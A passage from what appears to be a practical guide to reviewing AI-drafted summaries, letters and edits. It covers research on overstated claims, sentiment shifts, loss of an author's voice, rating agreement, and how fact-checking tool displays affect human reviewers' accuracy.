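The models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count with the models of late 2026. Research on somewhat later models suggests that the tendency didn't disappear quickly. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated broad scientific statements more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disfavored them. But the study measured which statements the model preferred, not what it writes when it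 summarizes a paper.

A second model may not catch overstated claims in a summary. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested leading models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs and verifying claims about the papers. The models often labeled overstated claims as fully supported. A human reviewer can do better by asking who took part in the study, how many people the result applied to, for how long, and whether the researchers recommended anything.

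### When a summary changes the overall impression

A summary can also change how favorable a text sounds. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.4% of cases. In 10.1% of cases the summary gave too much weight to the beginning of the source, so reviewers should take particular care with the later parts of long documents.

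To measure changes in sentiment, the team had a language model classify each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted the pairs that didn't match. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) reported the direction of these changes. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, found in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by the fourth. Only 1% to 2% of summaries made a negative review positive. In news interviews, the models most often made negative material neutral, but they also made a fair amount of neutral material negative.

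The researchers then tested whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

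The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a distorted summary can strongly influence readers, but not that a typical summary does. Participants also only said what they would do, without spending any money. Most of the models were small, and the one commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, was already old, so the 26% isn't a good estimate for current products.

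Reviewers should therefore compare the draft's overall verdict with the source's, as in step 5 of the procedure. If a customer's review mostly praises a radio but warns that it overheats, the draft should keep both the praise and the warning, in roughly the same proportion. Models can also change an essay's stance when asked only to edit it, which the next section covers.

### How human writers compare

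Human writers also leave things out and overstate findings. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes, and all of them differed materially from their transcripts, mostly by omitting facts. In about a tenth of the 886 material discrepancies, the note stated as definite something the speaker had been unsure about.

Given that audit, a reviewer shouldn't treat an older, human-written version of a document as a complete list of the facts. The audit doesn't prove that every clinician's note is bad, since a single AI model did the auditing and applied a strict standard, and one of the two collections consisted of deliberately brief summaries.

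In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, each of 70 simulated patient records had one summary by a doctor and one by GPT-4. Three other doctors rated each summary, with the full record available. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'. Overall, they gave the AI summaries 7.00 out of 10 and the doctors' 7.39.

These counts are probably too low, because the raters didn't compare every statement with the record. The raters were also co-authors of the study. Nobody told them who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. The result is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of summary were similarly accurate, but the model dates from 2023 and early 2024.

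Human writers did better than AI on research summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' claims were not significantly broader than those in the articles, and the odds of a broad statement were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse.

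Studies differ on whether AI or human-written summaries omit more. The doctors working with Shemtob rated the AI summaries as less likely to leave out important information. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing who had written which. They rated the AI versions as less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%, even though the two were rated about equally correct.

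Length may explain the disagreement. The Dutch clinicians rated the AI summaries as more concise than the physicians' summaries. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, the doctors' summaries were more concise. Raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 92% of ratings for doctors and 41% for GPT-4. In both studies, the more concise summaries left out more. An office that asks its model for shorter drafts should expect more omissions and allow more time to look for them.

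## Reviewing tone and the author's voice

A reviewer can check a date in a letter against a source document, but has no such reference for tone. Two competent people would word the same message differently, and both versions could be good. The reviewer still has to judge whether a draft is too cold, too cheerful or too confident, and whether it sounds like the person who will sign it.

### How differently experts write

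*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth College study by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of how much experts differ. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations from a rural hospital system's patient portal, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They used nearly all of these to train models and ran their tests on three smaller sets totaling 700 messages. Software compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and estimated how much text the clinician would have to add or delete.

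For 40 of the messages, three clinicians each wrote a reply. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have saved only about 24% of the editing, and the best AI drafts would have saved 25% to 26%. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as useful a starting point as a colleague's reply. Clinicians even disagreed about whether to tell patients what to do if their symptoms change, because some think these backup plans are more of a burden than a help.

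Other differences had less to do with taste. This table shows how often replies contained certain kinds of content. The AI figures are averages for three small models with no special instructions.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
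| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The drafts were sympathetic, but they went straight to explanations and advice and hardly ever asked questions. Adding descriptions of the kinds of content to the prompt raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%. The clinicians' figures may be higher than they would be in an ordinary inbox, because the replies in two of the three test sets were written by paid clinicians following the same list of content.

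Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft message to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, whereas a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only for a kind and professional tone might well have approved the draft.

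The drafts were also often too long. On one set of 300 real messages, clinicians would have had to delete about 93% of the small models' text, and the drafts would still have covered only about a quarter of what the clinicians wrote. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that doctors will benefit substantially only when they have to edit less than 30% of a draft. Even with the best drafts in the study, doctors would still have had about three-quarters of the editing to do.

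These are software estimates, because the hospital system wasn't using the models for live messages and the researchers haven't yet timed doctors editing the drafts. Burdick's colleagues say AI drafts save them about 25% of the time they spend on shorter messages.

### What can stand in for a right answer

Since there is no correct version to compare with, a reviewer needs something else to judge the draft against:

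- **A stated reader and purpose.** "For a tenant who has had no hot water for eleven days, so that she knows when the engineer is coming" is enough to rule out "Great news!"
- **Samples of the author's own writing.** Two or three messages that the author wrote for similar occasions, without a language model, show how they greet people, apologize and say no.
- **A short rubric.** This is a list of questions with a fixed choice of answers, so that every reviewer judges the same things.
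- **Agreement between independent raters.** If two people rate the same drafts without seeing each other's answers and usually agree, the rating probably reflects something in the text and not just one person's taste.

The percentage of drafts on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

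Suppose two reviewers each rate the same 100 letters as "warm enough" or "too cold", and each passes 80 of them. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both pass 64% of the letters and both fail 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. With the usual squared weights, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

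Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used this measure to find out how well experts agree about empathy. Three communication experts independently rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. They answered 21 questions taken from four sets of rating criteria. The median weighted kappa was 0.58, but it varied a great deal from question to question:

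| What the experts rated | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- |
| How much practical support, such as advice, the reply gave | 0.77 |
| Whether the reply tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| How far the helper shifted the focus to themselves | 0.70 |
| How far the helper validated the person's emotions | 0.39 |
| Whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 |

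The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a reply showed understanding. A rubric for tone should therefore use questions such as "Does the letter mention the eleven days without hot water?" rather than "Is the letter empathetic?"

Untrained raters were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different," which the experts considered dismissive. One of four untrained raters agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. An office that asks whoever is available to review the tone of a sensitive letter may get too favorable a judgment.

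The experts' ratings may not reflect how the replies felt to the people who received them. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the recipients. The experts' ratings barely matched these (a median kappa of 0.11), while untrained raters' matched somewhat better (0.33). Recipients and untrained raters might simply both give high scores out of politeness. But the mismatch is still a reason to ask a few real recipients what they think of a standard letter before sending it to thousands of people.

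The three experts were also co-authors of the study and had only a brief introduction to the criteria, so raters who practice together first might agree more. In an example from *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, 2025), two physicians reviewed 201 replies to patients drafted by a tool based on GPT-3.5. They developed a rubric together on about half of the drafts and rated the rest separately. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones, such as requests for paperwork.

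Each physician also said whether they would use any part of each draft. They agreed almost perfectly on clerical messages (kappa 0.81) but much less on general messages (kappa 0.26), where they would have used similar shares of the drafts (53% and 60%) but often chose different ones. If only one person in an office judges whether general replies are "good enough", the results largely reflect that person's preferences.

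Agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, because two colleagues can overlook the same problems. Low agreement is more informative because it usually means the question is too vague. The office should rewrite the question before blaming either rater.

### Checking a draft for tone

The check has four steps:

1. Read the draft once, without stopping, as the recipient would. Write down how it makes you feel and what you would do next.
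2. Mark every sentence that the author would not say. If you don't know the author well, use the samples.
3. Check certainty, warmth and formality against the stated purpose. Is the draft as sure as the author is? Is it as warm as the occasion calls for? Would the reader expect this degree of formality from this person?
4. If the model edited a text that a person wrote, put the two versions side by side. For each change, ask whether the author wanted it.

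The reviewer reads the letter as a recipient first because this is hard to do later. Someone who has studied a letter line by line knows what it is meant to communicate and can no longer tell whether a new reader would understand it. These steps are based on common sense and have not been tested, so an office should try them on a few old drafts before relying on them.

Here is an invented example. Ruth repairs old books, and she has damaged one that belonged to a customer's mother. She writes this:

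> Hi Tom, bad news about your mum's cookbook I'm afraid. The glue has got into the first few pages and I don't think I can save them. I might manage the rest but I won't know till Friday. It's my fault, I should of tested the glue first. Do you want me to carry on or would you rather have it back as it is? Ruth

She asks a language model to correct the grammar and gets this:

> Dear Tom, I hope this message finds you well. I wanted to share an update on your mother's cookbook. Unfortunately, some adhesive has affected the first few pages, and we cannot save them. We will restore the remaining pages by Friday. I sincerely apologize for any inconvenience this may have caused, and I truly appreciate your patience as we work to preserve this cherished family treasure. Kind regards, Ruth

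A reviewer who reads this as Tom learns about the damage only in the third sentence. By the end, Tom would believe that the other pages are safe and that there is nothing to decide. Comparing the two versions shows why:

| What to check | Ruth's message | The model's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | She might manage the rest and will know on Friday | "We will restore the remaining pages by Friday" |
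| Responsibility | "It's my fault" | "any inconvenience this may have caused" |
| Warmth | Plain and direct | "this cherished family treasure" |
| Formality | "Hi Tom", "your mum's" | "Dear Tom", "your mother's" |
| What Tom has to do | Decide whether she should carry on | Nothing |

The change in certainty is the most serious, because Ruth has made a promise she may not be able to keep. The missing question matters almost as much, since Tom might prefer to take the book away before she does anything else to it. "Cherished family treasure" matters least, but Ruth would never say it, and Tom may well find it insincere coming from the person who spilled the glue.

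The reviewer goes back to Ruth's text and makes only the corrections she asked for:

> Hi Tom, bad news about your mum's cookbook, I'm afraid. The glue has got into the first few pages and I don't think I can save them. I might manage the rest, but I won't know till Friday. It's my fault. I should have tested the glue first. Do you want me to carry on, or would you rather have it back as it is? Ruth

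A reviewer can be faithful to the author and still suggest changes. If Ruth had written "Your book's had it, sorry", the reviewer should tell her that this could hurt Tom and suggest a gentler sentence. But Ruth should decide, because she is the one apologizing. If the model had written the message from a few notes, the reviewer would have no original to compare it with and would have to rely on the notes and on samples of Ruth's other messages.

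### What models change when they edit

Real models make changes like these too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They tried five instructions, including one to make only minimal edits and one to correct only the grammar.

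One student concluded that the United States was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". An edit for grammar changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. A reviewer who read only the edited version would find fluent prose with odd logic, and could not tell what the student thought.

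To measure changes across all the essays, the researchers converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Students' own revisions shifted the embeddings a little and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

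Embeddings also respond to changes in wording, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay's argument has changed. The models also had the expert's comments, some of which were about content, so the instruction to "correct only the grammar" wasn't their only guidance. But this probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the changes were generally larger when the researchers left the comments out. The individual examples are the clearest evidence that meaning can change, but they don't show how often it does.

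Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of these used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. The rest had it write much of the text, and the share of their essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher than in the group without access.

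This is a relative increase. If 30% of the essays had been neutral without AI, for example, the share among heavy users would be about 51%. The increase doesn't show that using the model caused anyone to drop an opinion. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay. A reviewer should still check whether a draft takes its author's position, and the easiest way is to ask the author to state that position in one sentence before reading the draft.

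Similar differences appear in professional work. The team compared human and AI reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, using software to identify the AI-written ones. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. (The paper's summary gives the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper for being unclear. The conference forbade AI-written reviews, so the people who submitted them had reason to make them look like their own work, but the differences remained.

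It is hard to predict which way a model will shift the tone. In the essays on self-driving cars, the models increased both positive and negative language. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked older models to improve argumentative texts, including the same collection of essays. When they analysed Llama 3.1 more closely, nearly half of the texts had become noticeably more negative and just over a quarter had become more positive. On average, the texts moved slightly towards neutral.

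Many of these shifts were small. The original texts averaged only 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers counted any change of more than 20% of a text's starting score, so a change of 0.03 was enough for an average text. They concluded that the models had not really changed what the texts meant. This contradicts the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues, but the two teams used different models and measured meaning differently. A reviewer can't tell from either result how a model changed a particular letter, so the side-by-side comparison is still worth doing. Summaries can also shift sentiment, as the previous section described, but reviewers have to compare overall impressions because they can't match a summary to its source sentence by sentence, as they can with an edited text.

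### Whether authors and readers mind

People don't always edit AI text more heavily than text written by a person. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of research papers. Some were given the published abstract and others one that GPT-4o had written from the same paper. Participants earned a bonus if reviewers accepted their edited version.

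| What the editors received | Average edit, in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human abstract, source not given | 310 | 73.0% |
| AI abstract, source not given | 245 | 70.6% |
| Human abstract, source given | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI abstract, source given | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts less. They also found them more readable, and the more readable people found an abstract, the less they edited it. This fits the earlier evidence that people examine polished text less closely. But editors with doctorates made larger changes to the AI abstracts, perhaps because they had learned from experience to notice patterns in AI writing.

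None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant, so the lighter editing did no obvious harm. These editors were working on other people's research, though, and had no voice of their own to protect. The experiment shows that AI text can seem nearly finished to an editor, but the scientists who did the research might not have been content with the wording.

Readers often like text that a model has edited. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people familiar with machine learning compared three versions of the same abstract: the original, one that a model had edited and one that a model had written from the paper. They chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time.

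However, this preference came mainly from readers who knew which version was which, who chose the edited one 55% of the time. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference and couldn't identify the source better than chance. Of 33 abstracts that a model had written entirely, they attributed 20 to a human and only 3 to a model working alone. Some of the edited version's appeal may therefore have come from the idea of a human and a machine working together rather than from the text. The model was also a small one from 2024, and a better model's edits might do better with readers who don't know the source.

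Two reviewers in the study by Huber and Niklaus compared original arguments with rewritten ones, without knowing which was which. On average they preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time, but they gave the same answer on only 66% of the texts. If each of them preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time, they would have agreed on 67% by chance, so kappa would be about zero. They may both have liked the rewritten texts in general, but they didn't agree about which ones were better than the originals.

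Even a reliable preference for a rewritten text would not show that it is faithful to its author. Those two reviewers judged which text was better, but nobody asked the original writers whether they still agreed with the rewritten version. A rewrite can make an argument more persuasive but change what the author meant. An office can ask readers whether they like a text, but to check whether it is faithful, someone has to compare it with what the author wrote or ask the author.

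Authors can be satisfied with a text that sounds less like them. In the essay experiment, the heavy AI users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI. Asking "Which of these sentences would you not have written?" is better than asking authors whether they are satisfied, because it makes them look at each sentence.

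How much keeping the author's voice matters depends on the document. An appointment reminder doesn't need an individual voice, so if patients find the model's version clearer, the clinic should use it. But someone reading a job reference, an apology or a review of a colleague's work wants to know what that particular author thinks. The author should therefore read and approve the final wording, even if a reviewer has corrected it and everyone in the office prefers the model's version.

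## Using software to help the reviewer

Software can do part of the slow work of checking claims against sources. Some tools only search for evidence. Others also judge whether the draft is right, and these judgments can change how carefully the reviewer reads.

Suppose a tool checks the housing office's false claim that complaints about heating increased by 18%. It could display any of the following:

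| Display | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Search results | Links to the council's last two repairs reports |
| Quoted evidence | "Heating complaints fell from 1,150 to 943" |
| Explanation | The repairs report confirms a change of 18% in heating complaints |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence score | 90% |
| Highlighted words | "18%" shaded red because the model was unsure of it |

Anyone who reads the quotation can see that the claim is wrong. The explanation is true but hides the error, and the verdict and score give the reviewer a reason to stop looking. A tool can produce all six outputs from a single search, so whoever sets up the review has to choose which ones to show the reviewer.

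### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

The most detailed comparison of these displays is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI research laboratory Google DeepMind. The comparison used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating was treated as correct.

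The researchers then trained a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining results with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 results were "accurate", its confidence was 61%.

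The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, whom they hadn't selected for skill at fact-checking, to rate the sentences without the AI's help. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote and doesn't explain the difference.)

But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. The raters' majority votes were correct on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers combined the two, using people's votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later round, raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. Their majority votes were correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the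 combined accuracy to 91.3%.

We can rebuild these totals from the two groups of sentences:

| Who rated the 280 uncertain sentences | Right among the 280 | Right among the other 1,638 (AI's verdicts) | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 169 | 1,513 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People | 200 | 1,513 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People who saw evidence | 237 | 1,513 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The last total differs slightly from the published 91.3% because of rounding. The overall gain is small because people rated only 15% of the sentences, so an improvement of 24 percentage points on those adds only 3.5 points to the total.

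Even with the best arrangement in the table, 168 ratings were wrong, and 125 of them (about three-quarters) were for sentences that the AI had rated without human review. Some were false alarms, and others were false sentences that the AI had passed. An office that sends its reviewers only the claims the software is unsure about has to accept mistakes like these.

The totals are probably a little too high. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so it might not work as well on new ones. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% also isn't a fair test of the effect of showing raters the evidence, because the raters who saw it worked in a later round and may have practiced in earlier ones.

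### Why quotations helped and verdicts didn't

A fairer test compared ten separate groups of about 72 people, who worked at about the same time on the uncertain sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different display. Only the combination of search results and selected quotations made single raters significantly more accurate. The results for three of the groups show why:

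| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus explanations and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate worked out from the other two figures in its row. A chart in the paper puts the first group's overall score at 69.3%, but the first row's other figures fit 67.3%.)

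Raters who saw explanations and verdicts tended to agree with the AI. This helped them when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, as it was for about 40% of these sentences, they did much worse than unaided raters. The gains and losses roughly canceled out. Raters who saw only the quotations had to decide for themselves what the quotations showed. They gained less when the AI was right, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

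A quotation can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In this experiment, a program had verified that the quotations were exact copies of text from web pages, but no program had checked the reasoning in the explanations. A rater could therefore read a correct quotation and reach a better conclusion than the AI had.

The other displays did worse than the quotations. Search results alone barely changed accuracy (68.7%), even though raters spent the most time on them. Raters who saw AI arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy scored 64.9%, possibly because they had so much to read that they ignored the arguments. A verdict with a confidence score made people over-rely on the AI, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. With a verdict alone, accuracy fell when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant.

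The AI's verdicts do less harm when the AI is more reliable. Based on the figures in the table, raters who saw everything would do better than those who saw only evidence if the AI were right about more than roughly 74% of the sentences, assuming they relied on it to the same extent. But if the AI is very reliable, the rater may be unnecessary. On the full set of sentences, even raters with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone.

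Evidence also stopped making a significant difference as raters gained experience. In a later round, single raters without help correctly judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, slightly more than the earlier group had with quotations. When the raters' majority votes were combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Adding explanations, verdicts and confidence scores reduced single raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%.

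This is probably because practiced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the tool could add little, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. A tool that helped beginners may not help an office's experienced reviewers. It may also slow them down, because every display in these experiments made raters slower.

### Evidence and explanations in other studies

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a task closer to office work. They had a model extract facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. They then replaced some answers so that about 30% were wrong. Each of 162 people judged 15 answers with one of three kinds of help: the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or an AI explanation.

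Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups. But Irons and colleagues also reported how often people accepted an answer, and with both figures we can work out the catch rate. When 30% of the answers are wrong, it is (accuracy − acceptance + 30) / 60, with both figures as percentages:

| Help available | Average time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
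| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

People who read explanations were fastest but missed most of the errors. They were about as confident in their judgments as the other groups, and they trusted the AI that produced the answers more than those groups did.

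Overall accuracy hides this problem, especially when errors are rare. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with explanations would have scored about 95% and the group with the full article about 90%. The first group would look better despite missing 60% of the errors. Anyone comparing tools for reviewers should therefore ask for the catch rate and false alarm rate separately.

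The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. The people given these explanations also couldn't open the article. A tool that looks for problems and links to its sources might do much better.

Passages have limits too. When the answer was a list or summary, people with the full article were the most accurate. Their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant, but it is plausible because three paragraphs might not contain everything needed to check a list. People with passages also rejected more correct answers, possibly because they couldn't find enough support for them.

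Explanations seem to do less harm when people can also easily check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could read two source documents on the same screen, and some also saw an explanation. Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right. Those who saw explanations used the documents less, but went back to them when an explanation seemed weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarizes the same experiment, reports that explanations didn't increase over-reliance.

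While preparing the experiment, the researchers found that people asked only to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. They changed the question and added a time limit so participants would pay attention to the AI's output. A reviewer who has the source on screen and enough time may therefore have little need for an explanation.

A tool that recommends an answer can also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant usually hasn't responded. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The tool recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and highlights the supporting quotations and tables in the original documents. In an experiment with 66 law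 students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it.

Much of this success is probably due to the task, since finding the right line in a long file is slow but confirming a highlighted line is quick. The gains were largest on requirements that involved the most searching. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

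These results fit the DeepMind experiments fairly well. Evidence helped in most cases, and verdicts did the most damage when they were often wrong or when people couldn't easily check them. The average gain in the court experiment doesn't rule out over-reliance on wrong recommendations, since large gains in other cases could outweigh the harm.

### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Software that shows how uncertain a model's output is could in theory direct the reviewer to the claims most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words.

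None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% with no display). Scores for each step made people search the web less often (on 25% of questions instead of 34%) and click on fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

The scores may not have been good enough, since models are often too confident when they are wrong. Another problem is that shading depends on how likely the model was to choose each word. A model might split the probability between "starts" and "begins" when both are correct, but give a wrong date a high probability. A reviewer who checks only the shaded words would miss the date.

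People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought the score was the probability that an answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again.

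In the same project, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, and people only rated the answers and didn't have to correct them. But one of the incorrect answers gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high, and marking an answer like that as high confidence could do real harm.

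Confidence scores are more useful for sorting claims than for persuading reviewers. In the DeepMind experiments, the scores identified the sentences on which people did better than the AI, and raters didn't need to see the scores for this to work. An office can use scores to decide which claims reviewers check first, once it has confirmed that low scores go with more errors.

### What automated checkers find by themselves

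Software can also read a whole text and list possible errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. Litvak then gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools between March and June 2026. These are some of the results:

| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
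| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so an office that wants a second automated check should use a different model. Litvak also cites a study by a University of Chicago group in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

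The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One paper, for example, no longer included its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Simple software checkers also did poorly on omissions from clinical notes, as described in an earlier section.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments may have found real flaws in the original papers, but others were probably wrong, and a person would have to check them all. The 11 systems in the full results made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, so catching 93 errors this way is much less practical than it sounds.

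The exact scores are uncertain because software matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the results. Newer models have come out since, so the ranking is also out of date. As in any planted-error test, the errors may not resemble real ones.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) suggests that this last problem can be serious. The researchers studied corrections in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, whose journalists had confused names, dates and units, or written "youth employment rate" instead of "youth unemployment rate". They used software to put similar errors into other articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without searching the web.

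GPT-5.4 found only 38.8% of the wrong words in these artificial errors, and 78.7% of the words it marked were in fact wrong. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages and is low if either is low, was 52.0%. It fell to 16.9% when Iwamoto and colleagues tested the model on 147 real errors that Nikkei had corrected.

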